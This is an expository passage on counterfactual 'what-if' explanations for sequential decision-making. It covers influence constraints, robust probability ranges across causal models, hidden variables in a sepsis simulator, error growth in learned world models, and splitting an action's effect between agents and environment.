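In the grid world, a robot must cross a 4 × 4 grid from one corner to the opposite corner, and its moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and entering a dangerous square in the middle gives −100 and ends the run. The recording has 11 steps, and the robot enters the dangerous square at step 3. For k up to 6, the search finds no improvement because all the permitted paths lead back to that square. From k = 7, the robot reaches the goal in the what-if trajectory, and the expected reward is as high as it would be with no constraint.

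Kazemi and colleagues describe the successful paths at k = 7 as still influenced by the recording and therefore better informed than unconstrained ones. But from step 3 onwards, the recorded robot is on the dangerous square, where only one outcome is possible, so these steps provide no evidence about the noise. The what-if robot needs at least six moves to reach the goal. The recording can inform only the first three, so the rest are interventional for any value of k.

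The epidemic begins with nine susceptible people, one infected person and 20 vaccines. The recorded agent does nothing for seven steps, and the reward at each step is minus the number of infected people. Kazemi and colleagues report that the results improve steadily with both k and m once k is above 2. With no constraint, the agent ends the outbreak with a single change, by vaccinating the infected person at the start.

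Under the transition rules, the constrained what-ifs do not seem to be highly influenced by the recorded run, although the paper describes them that way. The first vaccination ends the influence, so the what-if agent can vaccinate only in the final steps, where the algorithm does not apply the condition. If the seven actions are numbered from 0 to 6, vaccination can begin at step 5 for k = 3 and at step 1 for k = 7. In this experiment, k effectively limits how early the agent can start vaccinating. The what-if repeats the recording until the first vaccination and is interventional from then on.

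This also explains why there was no improvement at k = 2, where the agent could vaccinate only at step 6, too late to affect any reward that counts.

The third experiment uses the sepsis simulation of Oberst and Sontag. The state includes heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and the doctor can switch three treatments on or off at each of ten steps. The patient dies if three or more vital signs are out of range. Kazemi and colleagues analysed one recording in which the patient died and one in which they were still in treatment at the end.

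For the patient who died, the outcome depended heavily on the first few treatments. Changing these usually leads far from the recorded path, so the search needs a high k, which weakens the influence constraint, to find a better outcome. For the patient still in treatment, k = 3 gives the same expected reward as no constraint. Kazemi and colleagues explain that treatments have very random effects in this model, and that the best what-if trajectory tends to stay close to a recording like this one.

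The second sepsis recording is the best evidence for the method. The patient neither dies nor leaves hospital, so the recording can provide evidence until the end, and the condition applies to most of the ten steps. But highly random treatments make supports overlap easily, and an overlap can be too small to noticeably change the probabilities.

### Why disasters are the hardest case

Stronger influence can never improve the best option the search finds, and may make it worse, because a smaller k removes options from the search. If the recording ends with the slip on the ramp, a search with k = 1 returns the slow climb instead of the corridor, and the manager gives up an expected saving of 8.

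If the recording continues after the slip, the condition rules out more what-ifs. A robot that avoids the slip is at the top of the ramp while the recorded one is waiting for repair, and the two have no possible next state in common. With k = 1, the algorithm therefore deletes the slow climb as well, although the episode strongly influences the one step the manager is asking about. An agent that avoids a disaster ends up somewhere the recorded agent was not, and under the condition this counts against the what-if.

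Many disasters, such as a patient's death or a robot's crash, also end the recording, so it contains no later chance events to inform a what-if in which the patient or robot carries on. People most want explanations for these episodes, but there may be no better sequence of actions that stays tied to what was recorded, or only one that changes the last few steps.

In the grid world, the search finds no better path at k = 6 but does at k = 7, so the failure at k = 6 means only that every better path is outside the permitted set. A hospital might misread a similar result, "no better treatment found", as meaning that the patient could not have been saved. An explanation that reports a failed search therefore has to give the value of k, and preferably the result without the constraint.

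The constraint can also exclude a correct answer. In the epidemic model, vaccinating the only infected person leaves nobody who could infect others, so the outbreak ends whatever the chance events were. This what-if is faithful to the episode because no inferred noise could change its result. It is also the most useful thing to tell a health official, yet the algorithm rejects it for every k up to 7. Overlapping supports are a sign that the episode may affect the prediction, but a prediction that does not depend on chance does not need them.

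A program could keep what-ifs instead of deleting them, and mark the steps at which the episode affects the probabilities. The manager would then learn that a slow climb had an 80% chance of avoiding this slip, and that the forecast for the rest of the delivery is based on how such deliveries usually go.

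## When several causal models fit the same episode

The Gumbel-max model gives the corridor door a 70% chance of being open, whatever happened on the ramp. Other causal models reproduce the same transition probabilities but give different counterfactual probabilities. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest values that each counterfactual probability can take in any causal model that fits the MDP.

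### From one probability to a range

They build on a method by Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, in which each noise value stands for a complete list of answers, with one next state for every state and action. One such list might include "slips on the ramp at high speed" and "finds the door open in the corridor". A causal model assigns a probability to every list. If the recorded step went from s_t to s_{t+1} under action a_t, the counterfactual probability of reaching s′ from state s under action a is

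(total probability of the lists that contain both s_{t+1} for the recorded step and s′ for the what-if step) / P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

To find the range, a computer searches for the probability assignments that give this fraction its smallest and largest values. The only restriction at this stage is that the assigned probabilities must reproduce the MDP. For example, the probabilities of the lists with an open door must add up to 70%.

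This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, but the number of lists grows exponentially with the size of the MDP. Lally and colleagues prove that solving it is unnecessary. Splitting any list into versions that differ only in the answer for one additional state and action leaves all the other totals unchanged. The range for the corridor therefore depends only on the probabilities for the corridor and for the recorded climb.

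We can find the corridor's range by counting. Out of 1,000 occasions, a fast robot would slip on 100 and the door would be open on 700. The MDP doesn't specify how these occasions overlap. All 100 slips could be among the 700 occasions with an open door, or all could be among the 300 with a shut one, so the chance of an open door after a slip can be anything from 0% to 100%. The range is narrower after a safe climb. Between 600 and 700 of the 900 safe climbs must coincide with an open door, so the chance is between 67% and 78%.

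In general, let p be the probability of the recorded outcome and q the ordinary probability of the what-if outcome. If the two steps have disjoint supports, the counterfactual probability lies between

max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p)  and  min(1, q / p).

The range is 0 to 1 whenever p is no larger than both q and 1 − q, so for the door, the answer could be anything from 0 to 1 if the recorded outcome had a probability of 30% or less. If p is above one half, the range can't be wider than (1 − p)/p. What-ifs are therefore least determined for rare events, which are usually the ones people want explained.

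### Irrelevant, or of unknown relevance?

This changes what the influence problem means. Kazemi and colleagues argue that the recorded step could not have led to either of the door's states, so "no observation can change their prior". That is true in the Gumbel-max model because its noise terms are independent. In other models, a slip can be strong evidence about a door. A slip makes an open door less likely if frost causes both slips and jammed doors, and more likely if a leaking forklift spills oil on the ramp and leaves the door open behind it. The return to 70% follows from the independence assumption, so the recording's relevance to the door is unknown rather than zero.

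The recording is irrelevant if the recorded outcome was certain, as it was for the robot stuck on the dangerous square in the grid world. In that case, p is 1 and both ends of the range equal q, so every causal model gives the interventional answer.

The width of the range is therefore a better guide than overlapping supports to how much a what-if step depends on assumptions. The corridor fails the test for one-step influence after both a safe climb and a slip, so an algorithm that prunes by support treats the two cases alike. But the corridor's forecast is uncertain by only 11 percentage points after the climb, compared with 100 after the slip.

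### Counterfactual monotonicity

When supports overlap, the range without further assumptions is often just as wide. Lally and colleagues narrow it by assuming counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. They motivate monotonicity with the three-state example in which the Gumbel-max model gives an answer they consider unreasonable.

| Next state | From state 0 (recorded) | From state 1 (what-if) | What-if under Gumbel-max |
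|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The recorded agent moved from state 0 to state 1. The Gumbel-max model raises the probability of state 2 from 0.60 to 0.65, even though the agent could have reached state 2 and didn't. Because the agent reached state 1 instead of state 0 or 2, the noise for those two states has the same upper limit. State 0 starts with the lower probability and needs a high noise value to be selected, so the limit reduces its chances more.

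Counterfactual monotonicity rules this out with two conditions:

- The recorded outcome can't be less likely in the what-if than it ordinarily would be from that state and action.
- An outcome that was possible on the recorded step but did not happen can't be more likely than it ordinarily would be.

Under the assumption, neither state 0 nor state 2 can become more likely in the example. Since their probabilities must add up to one, they stay at the interventional values of 0.40 and 0.60. The recording therefore has no influence here, even though the supports overlap.

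Lally and colleagues find this intuitive because the recording does not distinguish between states 0 and 2. But sometimes the absence of an outcome is informative. Suppose oil lies on the left of a ramp in 30% of runs and always makes a fast robot slide left. Without oil, the fast robot either slides right (30% of all runs) or reaches the top (40%). A heavily loaded robot slides left if there is oil and right if there isn't. If the fast robot reached the top, there was no oil, so the loaded robot would certainly have slid right. Counterfactual monotonicity keeps the probability of that at 70%, because the fast robot could have slid right and did not. The assumption therefore excludes the true causal model.

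Counterfactual monotonicity is also easy to confuse with two older assumptions that have similar names. In the ramp example, monotonicity meant that slowing down never causes a slip. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) uses pathwise monotonicity, under which a better treatment never leads to a worse result. Both assumptions need a ranking from better to worse, which counterfactual monotonicity does not require.

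### The ranges for overlapping supports

Under both assumptions, the solution has three cases. If the what-if repeats the recorded state and action, the recorded outcome has probability 1. If the supports are disjoint, neither assumption restricts anything, so the earlier formula applies. If they overlap, the upper limit depends on the type of outcome. Let r be the ordinary probability of the recorded outcome on the what-if step, with p and q as before.

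| Outcome of the what-if step | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| The recorded outcome | min(1, r/p) |
| An outcome that stability excludes | 0 |
| Any other outcome that was possible on the recorded step | q |
| An outcome that was impossible on the recorded step | min(1 − r, q/p) |

The lowest probability of an outcome is 1 minus the sum of the other outcomes' upper limits, or 0 if that is negative. For the recorded outcome, it is at least r.

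In the published version of the paper, Lally and colleagues give an example in which an agent in state 0 took an action and stayed there. The rewards are 0 for state 0, 2 for state 1 and 1 for state 2.

| Next state | Recorded action | Other action | Other action, given the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8% | 18% to 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 82% | 20% to 82% |

Stability rules out state 1, because the change of action divides its probability by 5 and that of state 0 by only 1.25. State 0 can have a probability of at most 8/10, or 80%, and state 2 at most its ordinary 82%. Since the two must sum to 100%, state 0 has at least 18% and state 2 at least 20%. The Gumbel-max model gives 62% for state 0 and 38% for state 2.

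Although these ranges are more than 60 points wide, they are enough to show which action would have been better. In advance, the recorded action was better, with an expected reward of 1.4 compared with 1.02 for the other. Given that the agent stayed in state 0 and earned nothing, the other action would have been better, earning at least 0.2 on average in every model. This minimum holds even without the two assumptions, because the 80% limit on state 0 doesn't depend on them.

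For the warehouse robot that drove fast and slipped, the formulas give a 2% to 20% chance that it would also have slipped at low speed. Stability as Oberst and Sontag define it would give exactly 20%, which is also the Gumbel-max answer. The range is wider because the program applies stability only to the recorded outcome. It therefore allows models that full stability rules out, in which a robot that climbed safely at high speed would have slipped at low speed.

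### Planning for the worst causal model

The ranges form an interval counterfactual MDP, in which each transition has a lowest and a highest probability. Lally and colleagues search it for the policy with the best guaranteed result. At each step, working backwards from the end, the program assumes the least favourable probabilities within the ranges and picks the action that does best under them:

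V(s, t) = max over a, min over P in the ranges, of [ R(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, t+1) ]

After the slip on the ramp, this reverses the choice between the slow climb and the corridor:

| Option | Expected cost under Gumbel-max | Expected cost over all allowed models |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, fast | 100 | 100 |
| Ramp, slow | 30 | 12 to 30 |
| Corridor | 22 | 10 to 50 |

The Gumbel-max search picks the corridor because it assumes average luck at the door. The robust search picks the slow climb because its penalty is at most 30, whereas the corridor's could reach 50. No rule keeps the robust search near the recording, but repeating the recorded steps involves no uncertainty, so comparing worst cases often leads back to them. Unlike pruning by support, the robust search can still leave the recorded path after a routine step, where the ranges are narrow everywhere.

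Lally and colleagues compared the two searches on 100 recordings per environment, each made with a random policy. Frozen Lake is a grid with holes in the ice, and in Aircraft a plane has to avoid another one. In the two versions of the grid world, the robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 or 0.4, and otherwise in a random one. The first two columns of results show the average reward under the causal model that is worst for the policy. The last two show the average width of the ranges, excluding transitions that are impossible in the what-if.

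| Environment | Robust search | Gumbel-max search | Width with both assumptions | Width with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 0.9 | 346 | 304 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Grid world, 0.4 | −81 | −230 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Frozen Lake | 37 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The robust search was bound to score higher in this comparison because it maximises the quantity in the table. The size of the gap is more informative, since it shows that in sepsis, a plan that is optimal under the Gumbel-max model can lose most of its value if another model is true.

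Results for individual recordings are more mixed. Lally and colleagues sampled 200 counterfactual MDPs from the ranges and drew 10,000 paths from each. For a recording in the less reliable grid world that narrowly avoids the dangerous square, the lowest total reward on any path was 14 with the robust policy and −598 with the Gumbel-max policy. For a recording that ends on the square, the lowest total was −698 with both policies. Both had to move far from this recording, and neither could guarantee an improvement. For a sepsis patient who died, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, but its worst path was worse.

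As with the influence constraint, the robust search can return the recorded actions even when better ones were possible. It can rank the recorded treatment above a plan that would have saved the patient in most causal models.

Building the ranges with the closed formulas was also 4 to 250 times as fast as sampling the Gumbel-max probabilities. For Frozen Lake, it took 0.4 seconds instead of 100.

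### Why averages cannot expose a wrong what-if

The ranges pass the check against a policy's true average reward, but the Gumbel-max estimate also comes close to that average, so the check can't show which method is right about a particular episode.

Three causal models of the ramp and the door illustrate why:

| Causal model | Door open after a slip | Door open after a safe climb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
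| Slips happen only when the door is shut | 0% | 78% | 70% |
| Ramp and door are unrelated (Gumbel-max) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Slips happen only when the door is open | 100% | 67% | 70% |

Slips make up 10% of fast climbs, so all three average to the same figure, as they must if counterfactual predictions average to interventional ones.

More data could not distinguish these models, because they differ only in how they divide the average among the episodes. Oberst and Sontag point this out about their own method of choosing patient records for doctors to review, which could select different patients under another causal model with the same average.

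The check is less likely to find other errors, such as mistakes in the code, when the ranges are wide. In the less reliable grid world, the true value is −40 and the average estimates run from −192 to 102, so a method with a sizeable error could still pass.

### When the transition probabilities are estimates

So far the MDP's probabilities have been treated as exact. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, a later paper by Lally and colleagues, extends the method to probabilities estimated from data. Each transition probability gets a confidence interval based on how often the transition occurred. The intervals are wide enough that, with a chosen probability (90% in the experiments), they all contain the true values. The counterfactual range then has to cover every MDP within the intervals and every allowed causal model of each one.

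Suppose the chance of a safe fast climb, estimated from data, is between 88% and 92%, and the chance of an open door is between 65% and 75%. After a safe climb, the highest counterfactual chance of an open door is 0.75/0.88, or 85%, and the lowest is (0.65 − 0.12)/0.88, or 60%. With exact probabilities, the range was 67% to 78%.

The 90% guarantee carries over to the counterfactual ranges, but it covers only sampling error. It depends on the assumptions of stability and counterfactual monotonicity, and more data doesn't make those assumptions any more likely to be true. The worst case can also be too pessimistic because, as Lally and colleagues note, the program sets each probability separately and so may combine values that no single causal model could produce together.

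They use the ranges to find what they call a minimal robust counterfactual intervention. The user sets a target for the total reward, and the program looks for the smallest number of changed actions, m, for which the average reward reaches the target even in the worst case. It tries m = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches the target. The same procedure can also take a successful episode and find the fewest changes that would have made it fail.

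The number of actions that must change depends on the causal model. Suppose the manager asks which single change would have kept the expected cost of the slip to 25 or less. Under the Gumbel-max model, the corridor would have, with an expected cost of 22. But no single change guarantees this under every allowed model, since the corridor could cost 50 and the slow climb 30. In the experiments, the Gumbel-max model often called for fewer changes than were needed to work in every allowed model, especially in Aircraft and the more reliable grid world. Those fewer changes would be enough if the Gumbel-max model were true.

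The worst-case rewards show the same pattern. With probabilities estimated from 100,000 simulated runs, the robust policies for Frozen Lake had an average worst-case reward of 34.6, compared with −4.8 for the Gumbel-max policies. Exact probabilities would have raised the robust figure only to 34.7. In Aircraft, the robust policies averaged −24.6 and the Gumbel-max policies −78.3.

In one recorded episode from the more reliable grid world, the robot ends up in a fire. With one change, the program alters the second action and sends the robot back towards the start. Most what-if paths then avoid the fire, but none reaches the goal. With two changes, it alters the action that led into the fire, and over 60% of paths reach the goal. These figures are for a causal model chosen to make the policy do badly. The number of wrong decisions in this episode therefore depends on the target. It is one if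 the robot should have stayed out of the fire and two if it should have delivered its load.

Few real applications have 100,000 recorded runs. The therapy data that Tsirtsis and colleagues used contain about 25 transitions for each combination of severity and theme. If 5 out of 25 patients improved, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 41%, and intervals that must all hold at once are wider. The range for a what-if based on such data would also include the uncertainty about the causal model.

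### Untestable assumptions and wide ranges

No experiment can test the assumptions that distinguish these models. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who received dose 4 of a medicine in a randomised trial and had a health score of 5. The average score is 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. If patients keep the same rank at both doses, Alice would have scored 6.9 at dose 6. If the ranks are reversed, so that patients who do badly on one dose do well on the other, she would have scored 12.6. Both models fit all the data the trial could ever produce.

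The first of these models adds the same noise to the average at every dose, as in the blood pressure example. This assumption determines what the model predicts would have happened to each patient.

De Lara concludes that the counterfactual part of a model is a choice, and that analysts should state it separately from the part that experiments can test. He thinks they should keep asking counterfactual questions, because people need them to define harm, credit and fairness to individuals. His proposal lets an analyst swap one counterfactual assumption for another without changing the testable part. Lally and colleagues make fewer choices. They describe the two they do make as optional, and give formulas for the ranges that result without them.

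In Lally and colleagues' experiments, dropping the two assumptions raises the average width from 0.55 to 0.65 in the less reliable grid world and by 0.05 or less everywhere else. They take this small increase as a sign that the assumptions do not exclude too many models. It also means that the assumptions add little precision, which was the reason for introducing them. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* reports that stability and pathwise monotonicity often make ranges much tighter, so the benefit seems to depend on the problem.

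The other half of the objection is that the ranges are too wide to explain anything. They also grow over time. If two steps in a row each have a probability between 18% and 80%, the probability of both is between 3% and 64%.

Whether a range is too wide depends on the question. Haugh and Singal consider a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for regular scans, and calculate bounds on the probability that the scans would have saved her. The details of her case matter, since a death soon after the refusal suggests an aggressive cancer that scans might not have caught in time. If a court asks whether the scans would more likely than not have saved her, any range entirely above 50% is narrow enough. On the ramp, the probability that driving slowly would have avoided the slip is between 80% and 98%, or between 80% and 100% without the two assumptions, so the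 manager can attribute the slip to the choice of speed without settling on a causal model.

For the corridor, the range is 0% to 100%, and the critic is right that this explains nothing. A figure of 70% would look more helpful, but it would depend on an assumption about ramps and doors that the manager may have no reason to accept. The wide range at least shows which fact is missing. If the door has a sensor, its log for that minute would replace the range with a definite answer.

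## Wrong simulators, hidden variables and the reactions of other agents

The door's position was missing from one robot's log. The problem is worse if a variable is missing from every log, because an MDP estimated from those logs can have the wrong transition probabilities. Even the ranges of Lally and colleagues, which allow for many causal models, are then calculated from the wrong probabilities. Oberst and Sontag deliberately created such a case in their sepsis simulation.

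### A thousand patients and a missing vital sign

A simulated patient leaves hospital only when all four vital signs are normal and the physicians have stopped every treatment. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. The reward is 1 for discharge, −1 for death, and 0 if the patient is still in treatment after 20 steps.

The simulated physicians saw everything, including who had diabetes. They followed the best policy for the simulator, except that they took some other action at random 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 of the physicians' patients, removed glucose and diabetes from the data, estimated an MDP from the rest and computed the best policy for that MDP. They expected this policy to do worse than the physicians, since it had less information and only 1,000 patients to learn from, and it did do worse on 1,000 new simulated patients.

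The new policy nevertheless scored higher in three evaluations based on the recorded patients. The first, weighted importance sampling, gives a recorded patient more weight if the new policy was more likely to make the same decisions. The second simulates new patients in the estimated MDP. The third averages the outcomes of five what-if trajectories per recorded patient, generated with the Gumbel-max model. The last two use the same MDP, and counterfactual predictions average out to the interventional ones, so their agreement was not evidence that either was right.

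Oberst and Sontag then looked at individual patients. They sorted all 1,000 by their actual outcome and by the most common outcome among their five what-ifs. About 10% had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. One of these patients had dangerously low glucose at several steps where the new policy would have stopped treatment. In all five what-ifs, this patient goes home.

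The model does not include glucose, and low glucose is fairly rare. Suppose glucose is normal in 85 of every 100 patients whose other three signs are normal. If treatment stopped, those 85 would go home and the other 15 would not, but a model without glucose gives all 100 the same 85% chance of going home. The physicians' knowledge probably made the error larger. They could see glucose and had reason to stop treatment mainly when it was normal, so nearly everyone they took off treatment when the other three signs were normal would have gone home. The slow runs on the ramp were misleading for the same reason when the robot slowed down only on wet floors.

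Inferring the noise does not correct the error. Patients cannot be discharged while treatment continues, so a step where the physicians kept treating gives no information about the noise for discharge. The what-if trajectory then uses the ordinary probability of discharge, which is wrong.

A doctor who compares the what-if with the patient's chart can see that treatment stops while glucose is dangerously low, which the averages don't show. The what-if is false as an account of what would have happened to this patient, but it is useful as a test of the policy because it shows which assumption makes the policy look good. Oberst and Sontag call this use "debugging".

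Chart review worked here because glucose was in the chart, although it was not in the model. Chart review cannot find a variable that nobody measured. The experiment also did not test whether doctors would notice the problem, since Oberst and Sontag knew what they had hidden. An overoptimistic model is most likely to be wrong about the patients with the most dramatic predicted improvements, so reviewing their cases can reveal errors in the model but is a poor way to find avoidable deaths.

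### When the simulator is a neural network

Many agents now learn their own simulator, called a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. A world model can produce what-if trajectories where nobody has written a simulator. Singh and colleagues built their explanations on DreamerV3, which learns a world model from the agent's experience and trains the policy in it.

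What-ifs are difficult to predict because they involve actions the agent did not take, while its experience consists mostly of actions its policy prefers. Singh and colleagues point out that the model has to predict well in situations the agent rarely visits, and that world models tend to forget dynamics that do not matter to the policy. Their user study did not check whether the model's predictions were accurate, but the group that saw the generated pictures reported more trust in the system.

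Errors can grow even if each single prediction is good, because the model uses its own output as the input for the next step. Let ε be the largest error in one step, and suppose that each step multiplies an existing error by at most L. After H steps, the error is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^{H−1}) = ε (L^H − 1) / (L − 1).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same growth rate. With an error of 1 cm per step and L = 1.2, the total error can grow to 13 cm after seven steps, the length of a COViz video, and to almost 1.9 metres after 20. If L is 0.8, as it might be for a ball settling in a bowl, the total error never exceeds 5 cm.

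Both patterns occur in practice. *SmallWorlds* (2025) reports that the error of one world model, MoSim, was fairly low over short periods but grew exponentially over long ones, while the errors of three others grew less. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), three models replayed the same 100 recorded robot actions. Their images were similar in quality at first, but by step 100 one model's images were severely corrupted in all three long tasks shown.

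### Does the model respond to a changed action?

Replaying recorded actions does not show how a model handles different ones. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measure this directly. They change an action slightly, record how much the true outcome changes (Δ) and how much the predicted outcome changes (Δ̂), and compute

AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖.

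A score of 0 means the model predicts the effect of the change exactly, and a model that ignores the action scores 1. If a harder push moves a cube 2 cm further and the model predicts 1.5 cm, the score is 0.25. Because the measure compares differences, a constant error in the predicted position cancels out.

One study trained the prediction part of a world model on three sets of 100,000 interactions and tested it on pushing a cube and inserting a peg. Training on an expert's actions gave similar errors in the predicted state with or without random noise added to the actions. But the version with noise was about 16% better at predicting the effect of a changed action in the first task and about 48% better in the second. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of this difference. A third version, trained on movements spread evenly over the workspace, did worst on both measures, so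 variety alone is not enough. These are early results from two tasks.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a larger test. The researchers gave world models 1,750 action sequences from 50 simulated tasks and compared the generated videos with what happened when the simulator executed the same actions from the same starting state. All six models trained only on expert demonstrations did worse on other actions. The error in the path of the robot's hands rose by 0.010 to 0.035 metres, and the share of visibly broken videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Some of the wrong videos looked plausible. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the errors, for example from 0.021 to 0.015 for DreamDojo.

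The errors also tend towards predicting success, which is what most robot training data show. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether world models still predict success when the action should fail. It altered successful actions so that the robot gripped too weakly, let go too early or overshot its target, among other faults. Across 12 model configurations, the models showed the failure in 12.8% to 87.2% of these cases. Further training on mostly successful demonstrations raised the smaller DreamDojo model's completion of ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but lowered its share of correctly predicted failures from 48.7% to 23.1%. WAN 2.1, which predicted failures best, completed only 58% of ordinary tasks, so its score may partly reflect a general difficulty in showing success.

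Suppose someone asks why a robot gripped a cup so firmly. A model with this bias would show a weak grip working just as well, so the firm grip would look pointless.

Further training on counterfactual actions can correct part of the problem. A model trained this way in *DreamTrue* (2026) scored 0.877 for following recorded actions and 0.883 for following counterfactual ones, where higher is better.

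### Keeping the same world

A world model has to respond correctly to actions and also keep the episode's chance events the same. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls this second requirement the "same-world constraint".

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, apply this to the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, where the player jumps over cacti that appear at random. Their world model is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture. They run it backwards to find the noise that would have produced the recorded picture, then run it forwards from that noise with a different action. The obstacles in the result differed from the recorded ones by 2.34 on a pixel measure, compared with 9.57 when they started from fresh noise. They use these what-ifs to train a policy, and prove that any causal model that fits the MDP gives the right result on average,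 but the choice of model still matters for explaining a single episode.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) tests more directly whether the recorded outcome helps. After observing an event, such as a disturbance that pushes a robot off course, a model tries to pick a command that would have worked, and the simulator replays the same event with that command. Models that used the observed outcome succeeded in 35% to 69% of events, compared with 9% to 25% for an ordinary predictor. A planner that had the true simulator but not the outcome succeeded in only 14% to 23%, so perfect knowledge of the dynamics did not make up for the lack of evidence about the particular event. Over three steps, the outcome helped much more when one disturbance lasted for the whole episode than when each step had a new one.

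### Searching for the best what-if collects errors

In the cases so far, a user or a test chose the changed action. Searching for the best alternative adds another source of error, because the search may select an action whose value is overestimated instead of one that is good.

Suppose ten alternatives would each have cost exactly as much as the recorded action, and the model's estimate of each cost has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the alternative with the lowest estimated cost will seem to save about 15, or about 25 if there are 100 alternatives, although the true saving is zero. The recursion of Tsirtsis and colleagues takes a maximum at every step, so an overestimate late in the episode also raises the estimated value of earlier actions that lead to it. *Second Thoughts* (2026) notes the same danger for agents that plan with world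 models.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could improve employment over a random one. A standard method, which estimates how each person would have done in each city and then picks the assignment with the best estimated outcomes, still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

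The usual precaution is to choose the assignments with one model and evaluate them with another, trained on separate data. This removes errors due to chance in one sample, but both models can have the same bias. For example, if both are too simple in the same way, they will overestimate the same people's prospects in the same cities. Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even if the models are accurate on held-out data and the original assignments were random. Their examples involve single decisions rather than the series of decisions in a what-if search.

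*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general limit. It calls a model exploitable if one policy is better than another in the model but worse in the real environment. If an agent can choose among all policies, including those that change over time, a model avoids this only if it ranks every pair of policies as the real environment does, or if all policies are equally good in either the model or the real environment. The paper also derives a horizon length within which no large reversal can occur.

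The theorem does not establish how often a search runs into such a reversal, and some measurements are reassuring. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards in one control task. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), the predicted reward of plans was about 2 points higher than the actual reward, and the gap grew slightly as the planning horizon rose from 10 to 30 steps. But the gap hardly depended on how the planner searched, which suggests that most of it came from how the model estimates value.

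*Dream-MPC* attributes its result partly to a short horizon and partly to replanning, in which the agent observes where it is after every step and corrects its plan. A what-if trajectory can't be corrected this way, because nobody can observe where the agent would have been.

### Who acts after the change

Even a perfect simulator needs as input how every agent behaves after the changed action. Suppose a second robot waits at the top of the ramp and will collect the first robot's load only if the load is upright. In the recording, the first robot drove fast and slipped, the load tipped over, and the second robot left. Assume that a slow climb would have kept the load upright.

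| First robot | Second robot | Load delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (as recorded) | Leaves (as recorded) | No |
| Slow | Leaves (as recorded) | No |
| Fast | Collects, as it would after a slow climb | No |
| Slow | Collects, as it would after a slow climb | Yes |

Slowing down seems to make no difference if the what-if replays all the later actions from the recording, but it saves the delivery if the second robot can respond. Replaying shows only what the action would have changed with everyone else's behaviour fixed. It can also produce absurd results, such as physicians who keep treating a patient who has been discharged.

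Clifford and colleagues let only the explained agent respond, which is enough when no other agent is acting. With several agents, a program needs a policy for each. In one experiment in *Look Back*, each agent treats the others' choices as part of the noise and keeps them fixed. This is correct in that experiment because the agents choose at the same time and cannot react to one another, but it would be wrong for the robot at the top of the ramp.

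Policies can be random too. If the robot sometimes picks a speed at random, that draw is one of the episode's chance events. Redrawing it could change the robot's speed on a later ramp for reasons unrelated to the first. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) therefore infer the noise behind the agents' actions as well as the noise in the environment.

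### Splitting the effect between agents and environment

Triantafyllou and colleagues also measure how much of an action's effect depends on the responses of later agents. Let τ(Y) be the recorded outcome and Y_a the outcome after changing one action to a, with all agents responding. Let Y_I be the outcome of a hybrid run, in which the first action stays as recorded but everyone later does what they would have done after the change. Then

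- total effect = E[Y_a | τ] − τ(Y)
- agents' effect = E[Y_I | τ] − τ(Y)
- reverse state effect = E[Y_I | τ] − E[Y_a | τ]

and therefore

total effect = agents' effect − reverse state effect.

The hybrid run cancels out on the right-hand side. The agents' effect is what the later responses would have achieved on their own. The negative of the reverse state effect is what the changed action adds through the environment once those responses are in place.

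They apply this to a version of the sepsis simulation in which an AI system recommends a treatment and a simulated clinician accepts or overrides it. In one failed case, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10. Overriding it with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, would have had an 82% chance of success.

| Treatment at step 10 | Later treatments | Chance of success |
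|---|---|---|
| Ventilation (as recorded) | As recorded | 0% |
| Ventilation (as recorded) | As after the override | 37.4% |
| Vasopressors | As after the override | 82% |

The later responses account for 37.4 of the 82 points, or 45.6% of the effect, and the patient's condition for the other 54.4%. Reporting only the 82% would suggest that one drug at step 10 would almost certainly have saved the patient, when much of the improvement depends on different treatments afterwards.

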